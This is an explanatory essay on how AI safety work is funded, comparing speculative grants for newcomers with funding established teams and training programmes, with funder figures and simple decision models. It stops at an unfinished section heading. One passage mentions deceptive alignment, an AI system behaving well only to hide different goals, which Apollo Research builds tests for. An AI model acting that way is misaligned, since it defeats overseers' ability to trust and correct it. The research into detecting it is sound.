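# Speculative AI Safety Grants as a Way to Attract New People, and the Choice Between Funding Existing Work and Growing the Field

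## Who pays for AI safety work, and how people enter the field

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because they pursue something their makers did not intend or because people misuse them. Some of the work is technical, such as studying the internal workings of a neural network (interpretability) or testing a model for dangerous abilities (evaluations). The rest is policy research, advocacy and journalism. All of this is *direct work*, which aims to reduce the risk itself. *Field-building*, which some funders call capacity-building, aims to increase the number or ability of people who do direct work, for instance by running a course or fellowship.

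Much AI safety work has no paying customers, so it depends on what funders choose to support. They can make *speculative grants*, which fund projects that will probably fail but would be very valuable if they succeeded. One argument for these grants is that they may attract *new entrants*, people who were not working on AI safety before. Funders could instead use the money to recruit and train new people directly, or to support teams that already do good work.

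### Who pays

AI companies pay for safety research by hiring people to do it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety teams, but these are a small part of their staff. Olson (2026), a Bloomberg columnist, roughly estimated the companies' staffing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* and concluded that the people focused on safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". Governments also pay for safety work mostly by employing people, at bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

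Grants for AI safety work come mainly from philanthropy, and most of that money comes from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It mainly spends the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and will likely commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a larger figure for 2025, over $1 billion, because that figure covers all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare.

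The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Outside evaluators (twelve in 2025) estimate how much good a further dollar would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decides how far to defer to each evaluator. Software turns these judgements into recommended amounts, which he can then adjust. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) puts the total for that round at $34.9 million, well above the forecast of $10–20 million. Nearly $10 million of this is in matching pledges, which pay out only if other donors give too, and some of the rest goes to causes other than AI. The earliest round listed in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, at the end of 2019, came to $2 million. The fund also makes Speculation Grants, which, despite their name, are advances that applicants receive before a round ends and often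 go to well-established bodies such as the RAND Corporation.

People with small and unusual projects usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which is now closing. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each on average. In nine years the fund gave away about a tenth of what Coefficient committed in one month of 2026. The outgoing managers give three reasons for closing it in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026): other grantmakers now run large programmes of similar grants, the managers have other work they think matters more, and some of their favourite grants, such as those to individuals or for-profit companies, created too much legal trouble for their size. About $0.9 million of the remaining balance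 will seed a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, whose grants will typically stay below $150,000. Most of the other $2.8 million will go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that applies SFF's allocation method to several donors at once.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers the remaining funders most broadly, but many of its numbers are guesses from public information, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. It lists $400 million for Coefficient in 2025, but Coefficient reports $351 million. Its 2026 figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, is double the figure for the first half of the year.

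| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | Coefficient Giving |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Survival and Flourishing Fund for 2025, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* for 2026 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
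| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20M | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |

Coefficient supplied about 70 percent of the philanthropic money in 2025, according to these figures. Its views on speculative projects and newcomers therefore matter more than those of all the other funders combined, at least until the others grow as projected in the table.

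### How many people do the work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) is the usual source for the size of the field. McAleese counts full-time equivalents (FTE), so two people working half-time count as one. He estimated about 400 FTE for 2022, including 300 in technical research. For 2025, he estimated about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work.

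He searched for organisations using Google and the AI research tool Gemini Deep Research, then looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn entries and published output. He described his estimate for each as an intuitive guess. His estimates included 40 technical FTE at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and several readers thought the company figures were low.

A commenter on the post pointed out, and McAleese agreed, that his count is closer to the number of staff at AI safety organisations than to the number of people working on AI safety. It misses academics who do relevant research without using the label, and the commenter suspected that it also misses many people at Chinese institutes. It overcounts in other places. The list gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 full-time equivalents, but an employee there thought that perhaps a quarter of them belonged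 on it.

The growth from 400 to 1,100 may also be overstated, because the later list covers more organisations. When McAleese redrew his curve, his estimates for earlier years rose too. The new version shows more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the old one showed fewer than 50. Part of that increase comes from a simplification, since he now assumes each organisation has been its present size since it was founded. One reader extrapolated from these revisions and suggested that the current technical figure might still be too low by 50 to 100 percent.

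A figure for one course provider also suggests that the count is low. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a careers-advice charity, nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact now have full-time AI safety jobs. Unless almost the entire field took BlueDot's courses, that number and McAleese's 1,100 cannot both be right under one definition of an AI safety job. The evidence therefore doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "somewhere above a thousand in 2025". Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026.

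### Ways in

The easiest way to enter the field is to take a course. BlueDot, with a staff of seven, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and student groups at universities such as Harvard do similar work on a smaller scale.

People who want to go further apply for a fellowship, typically a few months long, in which an experienced person supervises a newcomer's project. MATS, one of the leading research fellowships, began as a part-time project of Stanford students. IAPS, a policy institute, runs a three-month policy programme that drew thousands of applications in one round. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate from two field-building organisations that such programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026, and only around 300 fellows of other kinds. That is more than three times the number of full-time-equivalent technical staff that McAleese found in the whole field a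 year earlier. Even if the true number was twice as high, existing organisations would have to grow very fast to employ most of these fellows.

A personal grant suits someone who has no employer for the work they want to do. It might pay for six months of study, or a year of independent research after leaving a job. LTFF specialised in these grants, which ranged from $5,000 to $200,000 according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. BlueDot started making fast grants to individuals and new projects in 2026.

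A doctorate takes years but comes with a supervisor and an institution. McAleese's list includes more than a dozen university groups, among them the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt's group. Philanthropy also pays for some university work. In 2025, SFF recommended $170,000 for Angelina Wang's lab at Cornell.

Finally, organisations hire people who already have the skills but work on something else, usually another branch of machine learning. AI companies compete for the same people, and Coefficient Giving says that it now encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries. It has also begun to look for people itself through *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new AI safety initiatives. The project employs talent scouts and offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. The Future of Life Institute tried to attract academics with research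 grants as early as 2015.

### The project and the person

Whether a project is speculative or dependable is a separate question from whether the person doing it is new or established, though discussions of risky grants tend to merge the two. Lundin, for example, describes LTFF's niche as "early-stage, small, and speculative projects", grouping properties that often occur together. But experienced people also try speculative projects, newcomers also do dependable work, and funders pay for all four combinations.

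Epoch AI is an established team with a fairly safe project. It has published data and benchmarks on AI progress for years, and more money will very probably produce more of the same. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended a $68 million renewal over three years, more than double their support over the previous four years.

Resolution is a new organisation for alignment research (getting AI systems to do what people intend), led by Geoffrey Irving, an established researcher who has long worked on the problem. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution is its largest for AI safety to date. Coefficient speaks of "high conviction" and does not call the grant a long shot. It still counts as speculative here because the organisation is unproven and alignment remains unsolved, though readers who rate its chances higher may disagree.

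The Tarbell Fellowship puts new people into low-risk projects. It trains writers to cover AI and pays them a stipend while they work in professional newsrooms. The newsroom will very likely get its articles, but it is uncertain whether the writer will keep covering AI.

People who are new to AI safety may already be senior in another field. Jacob Tsimerman has a short record in AI safety but holds the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help him set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The project is speculative because no one knows whether they will come or what they would contribute.

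A grant can help the field grow even if the project it funds fails, because the person who ran it may learn the field and stay for twenty years. A successful project, meanwhile, may not bring anyone new into the field.

### What the same dollar could do

To judge either outcome, a funder has to consider the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the grant. *Displacement* is the part of a grant's apparent effect that replaces work, workers or money that would have been there anyway. 80,000 Hours illustrates both with the example of BlueDot, whose course has nearly 1,000 former students now working full-time on AI safety. If the course made each of them about 10 percent more likely to join the field, BlueDot can claim the equivalent of about 100 careers. The other 900 or so are displacement, because those people would have joined without it. Displacement is greater still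 if some of the 100 took jobs that equally good applicants would otherwise have filled. The 10 percent is an assumption made for the example, and the number of careers BlueDot can claim is proportional to it.

Grant money can keep an existing team going, try an unlikely idea, or bring someone new into the field. Sometimes one grant does two of these, but the costs are very different. Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for its work on AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even when nobody can trust them. A million dollars covers about ten days of that grant and would have paid for more than twenty LTFF grants of average size.

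Established groups also have uses for more money. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated how its process would distribute an extra $15 million. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, would have received $1.2 million on top of the roughly half a million dollars recommended for it in the actual round.

More money may come from the staff of AI companies, but grantmakers' time is also scarce. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down good proposals and says staff time is the main limit on its impact. Making twenty small grants to strangers takes far more of that time than funding Redwood for ten more days.

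## The case for speculative grants as a way to draw people in

Funders who make speculative grants hope that the project will succeed, or that the money will bring in someone who would otherwise have stayed out of AI safety. The arguments for these two benefits are quite different.

### Paying for projects that will probably fail

In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was willing to fund projects with a 90 percent chance of failure. He compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a funder who cares only about the average should value them equally. If the risky grant could prevent 6,000 deaths, that funder should prefer it, even though it will probably fail.

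Karnofsky suspects that philanthropy resembles venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which some people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill when hardly anyone else would. He also thinks philanthropists are well placed to back long shots, because they don't need to make a profit or justify each decision to a wide public.

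These examples show that big successes happen, but not how often, because nobody lists the failed grants beside them. Later the same year, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) offered $1,500 to anyone who would study the question.

A funder can improve the odds by backing many long shots at once. Suppose that 20 projects each have a 2 percent chance of success and that they are independent, so one failure doesn't make another more likely. Each project fails with probability 0.98, and all 20 fail with probability 0.98^20, or about 0.67. The chance of at least one success is therefore

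1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33, or 33 percent.

At LTFF's average grant size, the 20 projects would cost about $850,000. Funding 35 projects would raise the chance of at least one success to just over 50 percent, and reaching 90 percent would take 114.

Projects in the same field are rarely independent, though. Suppose all 20 rely on one assumption, such as that researchers can read an AI system's goals from its internal activity. If the assumption is false, every project fails. The table keeps each project's overall chance of success at 2 percent and varies the chance that the assumption is true.

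| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Each project's chance if it is true | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no shared flaw) | 2% | 33% |
| 50% | 4% | 28% |
| 25% | 8% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 10% |

The average number of successes is 0.4 in every row, but a shared flaw makes successes cluster. In the bottom row, the funder gets no successes 90% of the time and about four the other 10%. The funder loses nothing from this if each success adds something of its own. But if the field needs only one solution to a problem, the extra successes are mostly wasted, and the funder should pay for variety.

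Engineers face a similar choice when they don't know which design will work. Nelson (1959) studied this choice for the US Air Force in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, and Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through an example that Nelson published in 1961. A prototype fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build. Test flights then show whether the design is good or poor, with a 40 percent chance that it is good. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes $100 million and 50 months. The expected total with one prototype is $90 million and 58 months. Building two and finishing the better one lowers the expected total to $88 million and about 51 months, because the chance of having at least one good design rises to 64 percent.

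Scherer objects that Nelson ignored the cheaper plan of building one prototype at a time and starting again if it is poor. With up to three attempts, this costs about $80 million but takes almost 66 months. Parallel attempts mainly save time, so they appeal most to funders who expect dangerous AI soon.

Nelson recommended parallel projects where the advance would be large, nobody knew which approach was best, and the early stages cost little compared with the whole. AI safety research fits this description fairly well. A $40,000 grant is tiny compared with Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. But the savings Nelson described come from finding out early which design is better, and AI safety has no equivalent of a test flight. After six months of theoretical work on alignment, a funder may still not know whether the idea is any good.

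Even someone who can try only one thing at a time may have reason to begin with a long shot. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, considers a searcher who pays to investigate options one by one and finally keeps the best. If an option costs c to investigate and has a probability p of paying R, and otherwise pays nothing, its priority (leaving out interest) is

z = (pR − c) / p.

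The searcher should start with the project that has the highest priority, z. Suppose a safe project costs 1 and has a 50 percent chance of returning 4, while a long shot costs 1 and has a 2 percent chance of returning 100. Both have an expected net gain of 1, but the safe project's z is 2 and the long shot's is 50. The searcher should try the long shot first because the safe project is still available if the long shot fails and unnecessary if it succeeds.

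The benefit can be small. In Weitzman's main example, which includes interest, starting with the long shot is worth 56.3 and starting with the safer project is worth 55.9. He assumes that the searcher has no deadline and will use only one result, whereas an AI safety funder may run out of time and can use many results. The formula is a reason to try some long shots early, but it doesn't show how much of a budget they should get.

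### What a grant does for the person who gets it

None of this depends on who does the work. The argument about people is easier to see in a particular career. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) includes several accounts from people who now work in the field, one of them from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception.

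Someone handed Hobbhahn *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week at university in 2015. He went on to a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. In 2022 he began safety research on the side with a personal grant from LTFF. He then paused the doctorate and joined MATS in early 2023. There he came to think that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well only to hide different goals, and that nobody was developing tests for it. He founded Apollo to develop such tests.

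Hobbhahn says he had wanted to work on safety but worried about money and career stability. Once he had the grant, "there was no excuse anymore". Knowing that somebody thought he was good enough to bet money on also motivated him.

The grant probably sped up a move Hobbhahn had been planning for years. He also says that Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS, and philanthropists supplied Apollo's starting capital, so the personal grant was one of several things he needed. Bergal works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which funds MATS, and she describes her selection as partly cherry-picked. The selection leaves out anyone who took a similar grant and then went back to their old career.

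Still, his account shows how financial relief can matter to someone who is already willing. Such relief does less for a person who has never thought about AI risk, since money wasn't what kept them away. A six-month grant may also be too little for someone with a family and a good salary, because they would still have to worry about their income after it ends.

Other kinds of spending can also provide the encouragement that Hobbhahn describes. Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI for 80,000 Hours, told Bergal about a 2022 workshop on AI risk where the organisers spent an "absurd" amount on each participant. He took this as a sign that they thought it was worth his time, in particular, to think about the subject. But a grant is only encouraging if the funder turns other people down, so a funder who lowers their standards to make a larger number of speculative grants gives each recipient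 less reason to feel chosen.

A grant also lets people find out whether the work suits them. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, was close to accepting a job at the trading firm Jane Street after his degree, but instead spent a year on three AI safety internships. He describes the first as "kind of useless" for impact, and the third was also a poor fit. But the year convinced him that safety research was a real career with jobs he could get, and he then joined Anthropic, where he discovered that interpretability suited him very well. His employers paid for that year, but a grant can pay for a similar experiment. The funder also learns something, because it can judge the work produced. *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, a listing for Speculation Grants, gives testing one's fit for a career as one reason to apply.

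Finally, grants can influence people who never receive one. Someone who hears that a stranger got money for an odd idea may start to prepare a proposal, learn the necessary mathematics or save up to leave a job. Newcomers have little reason to do any of this if funders support only people with a track record, but a one-in-five chance of a grant may justify a few months of evening work. This could be the largest effect, since far more people hear about grants than get them, but it is the hardest to observe. It depends on people believing that the money will still be there when they are ready, and LTFF's closure makes that harder to believe.

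### Getting past the need for credentials

Some newcomers are willing and able to do the work but can't prove it. Steiner (2021) argues in *How to turn money into AI safety?* that this had become a bigger obstacle than a lack of talent. Funders don't have time to examine every proposal closely, so they look at credentials, previous work and what respected researchers think. A newcomer can get these by joining a research organisation, but each organisation can take on only as many people as its experienced staff can supervise.

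New organisations could provide more places, but their founders also need a reputation before anyone will fund them. In Steiner's account, new groups therefore come mainly from people who earned a reputation in an existing group and then left. The number of organisations can grow exponentially this way, but only as fast as the existing ones produce trusted founders. Steiner concludes that this growth needs to start well before the field needs the extra capacity.

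Grantmakers could make up for missing credentials by getting to know applicants better. Steiner imagines a long conversation every day for a week, or four days spent on one proposal. But he thinks lowering the standard for small grants might be more cost-effective. An investor can hold many risky shares as long as they don't all fall together, and a funder can similarly back many risky applicants. How far funders can lower the standard depends on how well a quick check catches frauds, and Steiner says he doesn't know much about that.

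The most practical argument for speculative grants is probably that they let newcomers build a record. Someone without one gets $40,000, does six months of research, and can then show it to an employer or another funder. However, Steiner doesn't think most researchers should work alone. Colleagues are a good source of ideas, and many projects need several people. Most of his proposals are for courses, training places and larger organisations.

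Many more newcomers now get a first credential through fellowships than when he wrote, but there may not be enough organisations to employ them, so his point about founders matters more now.

The commenters on Steiner's essay disagreed about what a lot of new money would do. One wrote that nobody understands AI safety well enough to say what good work looks like, so people would learn to do whatever impressed the funders. That worry applies to people who prepare because they expect a grant. Another commenter thought scarce money makes the problem worse, because each time funders reject someone, that person loses some idealism and starts to guess what funders want. Both effects seem plausible. A funder might reduce them by accepting odd proposals and explaining its rejections, but this would take more staff time, which is already short.

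### Speculation Grants and prizes

SFF's Speculation Grants are mainly advances, but they also let one person, called a Speculator, approve a grant without persuading a committee. This could help an applicant whom most funders would overlook. According to SFF, about 40 Speculators shared a budget of about $20 million as of February 2025.

The applicant must submit a full application, which also counts for SFF's next regular round. Any Speculator can then approve a grant, sometimes within a week. SFF later subtracts this money from the amount recommended in the regular round. If an applicant receives $50,000 early and the later recommendation is $120,000, SFF pays the remaining $70,000. If the recommendation is only $30,000, the applicant keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more.

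The evaluators in the regular round also judge the Speculator's choice. In SFF's example, a Speculator called Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute, which leaves her with $150,000. The evaluators later decide that this grant was worth as much as $33,000 spent on the best use available in that round. Tallinn decides how much to top up the budgets. If he adds three times the assessed value, Alice's budget rises by $99,000 to $249,000. If the evaluators had thought the grant worthless, her budget would have stayed at $150,000.

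Alice doesn't receive any of this money, but a larger budget gives her more influence. To get a larger budget, she should back applicants the evaluators will like, which discourages unusual choices. She can still fund projects that only she believes in. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* warns that individuals choose these grants, which may not match the fund's long-term aims. A newcomer may also need to find or start an organisation first, because SFF doesn't usually fund individuals, although a sister organisation does.

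Manifund, a platform for charitable projects, also gives individuals budgets to distribute. One of them is Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd (2024) explains his $25,000 grant to a programme that recruits experienced academics from outside computer science. He thought that some of its research was unlikely to succeed but could be critical if alignment proved harder than he expected. He also valued the people it had brought in, such as Gabriel Weil, who studies how tort law could make AI companies liable for harm. But he wrote that he didn't really know how to evaluate this research, and that his money made little difference because the programme already had a large budget.

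A prize removes the need to judge applicants. The sponsor describes a problem, announces a reward and explains how judges will choose the winner. Anyone can enter at their own expense, and the sponsor pays only for the best result. In 1418 the office in charge of Florence's cathedral invited anyone to submit a design for its dome. It deliberated for more than a year and chose Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a 10 percent improvement in its film recommendations, and 5,169 people and teams submitted entries.

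For a newcomer, a prize solves the problem of credentials but makes the financial risk worse. Most entrants do the work and receive nothing. Prizes therefore suit people who have savings or can work in their spare time, while a grant would have suited Hobbhahn better. (Retroactive funding, which pays for finished work without announcing a contest, has the same drawback.)

Economists have often advised contest sponsors to restrict entry, because people make less effort when they have many rivals. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested this advice on 9,661 contests at TopCoder, a site where skilled programmers compete to write algorithms. Extra competitors lowered the general standard of the entries but made an exceptional one more likely. When a problem drew on several areas of knowledge and the right approach was hard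 to predict, this benefit outweighed the loss of effort, and the winning entry improved.

AI safety has plenty of problems of that kind, so a prize open to everyone makes sense in principle. But TopCoder could score every solution objectively, and for many AI safety questions nobody knows how to do that. Open entry could also waste effort if hundreds of people each gave up months for one prize. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, a theoretical paper on competing firms, argues that uncertainty justifies some duplicated research but that too many firms may enter.

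### When disaster is the likely outcome

Some people want funders to go much further and back projects that seem bizarre. They believe that AI will probably cause human extinction and that most current safety work won't prevent it. They expect unusual projects will probably fail too, but think a few might change the outcome completely. They doubt that one more successful evaluation project would make the world radically safer, but think finding a way to increase human intelligence might. They worry little that an unusual project could go terribly wrong or damage the field's reputation, because they see extinction as the default outcome and think nothing could be worse.

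Proponents of speculative grants complain that funders rarely discuss strange projects seriously, just as funders were once slow to take an interest in AI governance. They don't claim that any particular strange project is good. Unusual projects might also attract unusual people. For example, a pastor who would never apply for a research fellowship might lead a project that helps churches think about AI.

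A simple model shows when the argument works. Suppose humanity survives if the quality of its preparations for AI exceeds some threshold, and the possible results follow a bell curve. If the average result is two standard deviations below the threshold, the chance of survival is about 2 percent. Doubling the spread of results, without improving the average, raises this to 16 percent. But if the average result is one standard deviation above the threshold, doubling the spread lowers the chance of survival from 84 to 69 percent. For the same reason, a football team sends its goalkeeper forward in the last minute only if it is losing.

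The argument depends on how bad the situation is, and even a 95 percent chance of extinction may not be enough to justify a strange project. One person who gives that figure may believe that every likely future is dangerous and has a 5 percent chance of ending well. A strange project that raises the chance to 6 percent is a clear improvement. Another person may give the same figure because they are unsure how hard alignment is. They think there is a 95 percent chance that it is so hard that nothing will work, and a 5 percent chance that ordinary research and regulation will be enough. On this view, a strange project can't improve the odds, but it can interfere with ordinary work that would have succeeded. If it has a 10 percent chance of ruining that work, the overall chance of survival falls from 5 percent to 4.5 percent.

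This is a good reply, but it leaves out the cases between the two extremes, where ordinary work might fall just short and an unusual project might make the difference. It would be surprising if there were no chance of this. The argument for unusual projects depends on how likely these middle cases are compared with those where ordinary work would have succeeded, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate either.

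The possible harm matters more to people who are less pessimistic, because they have more to lose. Weitzman notes that his model can include an accident that ends the search and destroys every reward. The earlier long shot costs 1 and has a 2 percent chance of paying 100. Someone who already has a result worth 10 should try it, since that raises the expected value to 10.8. If there is also a 10 percent chance of an accident, the expected value falls to 9.6, so they should not try it. Someone who has nothing should still try it, because the attempt is worth 0.8 on average even with that risk.

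Most small research grants carry little risk of this sort. If a newcomer spends six months on an interpretability idea that doesn't work, the funder has lost $40,000 and other researchers can carry on as before. A public campaign is riskier because a politician who has a bad experience with one AI safety group may refuse to meet the next. Karnofsky advises funders to consider the worst plausible case as well as the best, and to spend more time looking for counterarguments when the worst case is serious.

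## The case for recruiting and training people directly

A funder who wants more people in AI safety can pay for the student groups, courses, fellowships and events where people learn about the subject and find work in it, instead of waiting for them to propose projects. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team does this. Bergal, who works on the team, reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that it has 11 staff, who make up a third of Coefficient's AI grantmakers, and that it gave away over $150 million in 2025. That is more than four times what LTFF granted in nine years. The biggest recipients include MATS, BlueDot and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that houses several safety organisations.

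### The multiplier argument

According to the *multiplier argument*, someone who takes a little time from direct work to persuade an equally talented friend to do it for life nearly doubles their own lifetime impact. Bergal calls this version naive, because the gain depends on how good the recruiter's own work would have been and how easily they can persuade people of similar talent. The friend also needs a job that someone equally good wouldn't have filled anyway.

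The gain from recruiting, compared with what the recruiter gives up, is

multiplier = (a × p × j) / c.

Here a is the friend's productivity relative to the recruiter's, p is how much the recruiter raised the friend's chance of joining, j is the share of the friend's work that nobody else would have done, and c is the fraction of the recruiter's career spent recruiting the friend. Recruiting beats direct work if the multiplier is above 1. The table starts with a recruiter who spends 1 percent of a forty-year career, or about five months, on one friend. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

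| Assumption | Careers gained | Careers spent | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend is equally able, joins only because of the recruiter and displaces nobody | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| The friend is half as productive | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 |
| The recruiter raised the chance of joining by only 10 percentage points | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Another applicant would have done half of the friend's work | 0.025 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
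| Recruiting takes 15 months instead of 5 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.8 |

These figures, including the 10 percent that 80,000 Hours assumed for BlueDot, are only illustrative. But they show that an enormous multiplier can disappear even when no single assumption is absurd.

Bergal gives most weight to the chance of changing someone's career, citing Coefficient's surveys and individual stories as evidence. Some of those stories involve very little effort. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, thinks he probably owes his job to a conversation in a hot tub with Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, at a student retreat. A fair estimate of the time and money required has to include the retreat and the conversations that didn't change anyone's career.

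The friend may also be much better at the work than the recruiter. 80,000 Hours argues that the best people are far more productive than their peers, and that organisations often see a large gap between their first and second choice for a job. If so, one exceptional recruit could contribute as much as many ordinary ones.

Recruits can bring in others. Ryan Kidd attended the pilot of MATS, sent an organiser a document on how he would improve it, and has helped lead it since late 2022. If each recruit brings in r more on average, and those people do the same, the total gain is multiplied by 1 / (1 − r), which is 1.25 if r is 0.2 and 2 if r is 0.5.

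The multiplier can also be negative, because a recruiter doesn't control what people do afterwards. One commenter on Kidd's essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) helped with recruiting workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, between 2018 and 2020. In the clearest case of the commenter influencing anyone, a participant with no interest in AI safety decided to work on it, then a few months later took a job making OpenAI's systems more capable. The commenter still thinks the workshops did more good than harm.

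People who worry about this point out that concern about AI risk also played a part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Bergal's readers argued that if field-building is to blame for those companies, it has probably done more harm than good. Bergal replies that it should then also get credit for the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risks, and that without the movement the world would face the same dangers with less preparation. She also thinks that so much money and talent now goes into AI for other reasons that a few extra recruits will hardly speed it up. Her second point is stronger because it concerns the effect of additional funding now, while nobody can test how the AI companies would have developed without the movement.

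### Should researchers become recruiters?

Bergal thinks that many marginal hires at organisations such as Apollo, Redwood, METR and Anthropic's safety teams could found a field-building organisation or join one early, and that they would do more good there. A marginal hire is someone an organisation would only just choose to add. This is her intuition, and she says she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work.

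An established laboratory that loses a marginal hire can often find someone almost as good, but a new organisation may never exist if its potential founder stays in a research job. In 2021 Bergal divided her time between grants for technical research and grants for capacity-building. She later chose capacity-building because she thought it was several times more valuable, perhaps ten times. She adds that the opportunities in technical research now look much better than they did then, so the gap may have shrunk.

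These people might not be good at it. When Bergal put her claim to Shlegeris, he said he didn't know how many of them had the ability, but that those who did should strongly consider it. A commenter on Kidd's essay thought people should usually get experience in the field before founding anything, because a founder has to make hard judgements without a mentor and may never get clear feedback. Another commenter asked whether Apollo had anyone highly experienced when it started.

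Fear of failure may also keep people away. 80,000 Hours says that people move from direct work into field-building more easily than the reverse. One of Bergal's readers therefore suggested insurance for the people she most wants to see try. If their project failed and they couldn't find another decent job, Coefficient would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. This would cost at most $300,000 per person, and the reader expected most people to find work within months. The insurance would address the money worries Hobbhahn described, but the funder would pay only the people who needed it.

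Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees with Bergal that the field does too little capacity-building, but he doesn't think people have to choose between that and direct work. He says the two support each other, and he wants people who do direct work to spend more time helping newcomers. Research gives newcomers something to join, and researchers make the best mentors for other researchers. Money for an established team can therefore help the field grow if the team makes time for newcomers.

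Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, described MATS and Redwood as two approaches to getting more technical safety research done. MATS trains people who mostly go on to work elsewhere, while Redwood employs researchers and directs their work. He thought it very unclear which approach was better, but called MATS "at the very least competitive" and said that anyone who had advised against working on it in its early days had turned out to be badly wrong. His praise for the other approach is generous, but he was talking to an employee of a major Redwood funder, and Redwood has hired people through MATS.

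### How training differs from paying for projects

To get a speculative grant, a newcomer usually has to know which questions are open, choose one and convince a stranger that they can make progress on it. A fellowship selects the person first and provides an experienced mentor, who often has a project ready. This suits able people who know little about the field, and the mentor can quickly tell them when they are wasting their time.

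Being around other people also helps. Bergal suspects that events, especially in person and with others at the same career stage, lead people to seriously consider a change they had only thought about in the abstract. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, says that members of Harvard's student group believed in him and kept pushing him to apply for things. Someone who gets $40,000 to work alone at home may have nobody to encourage them in this way.

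Training also seems more dependable than producing books and videos about AI risk, most of which reach few people while a handful are very influential. In Bergal's experience, programmes and events can have a sizable effect without being exceptionally good. A funder who pays for them doesn't need one huge success to make up for many failures.

Funding a training program also saves the funder's time. Coefficient can make one grant to MATS and let MATS choose the fellows, whereas it would have to assess each personal grant separately. But MATS has become much more selective. Kidd writes that it accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. It also accepted all the mentors who applied in 2022, but only 27 percent for winter 2026. A talented person with an unusual background could easily be rejected, and a small grant might then be their best chance.

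A person may need both a grant and a training program at different times, as Hobbhahn did when he went from a personal grant to MATS. Fellows sometimes develop their own ideas, as he did, but most work on something their mentor already thinks is promising.

### Does training narrow the range of ideas?

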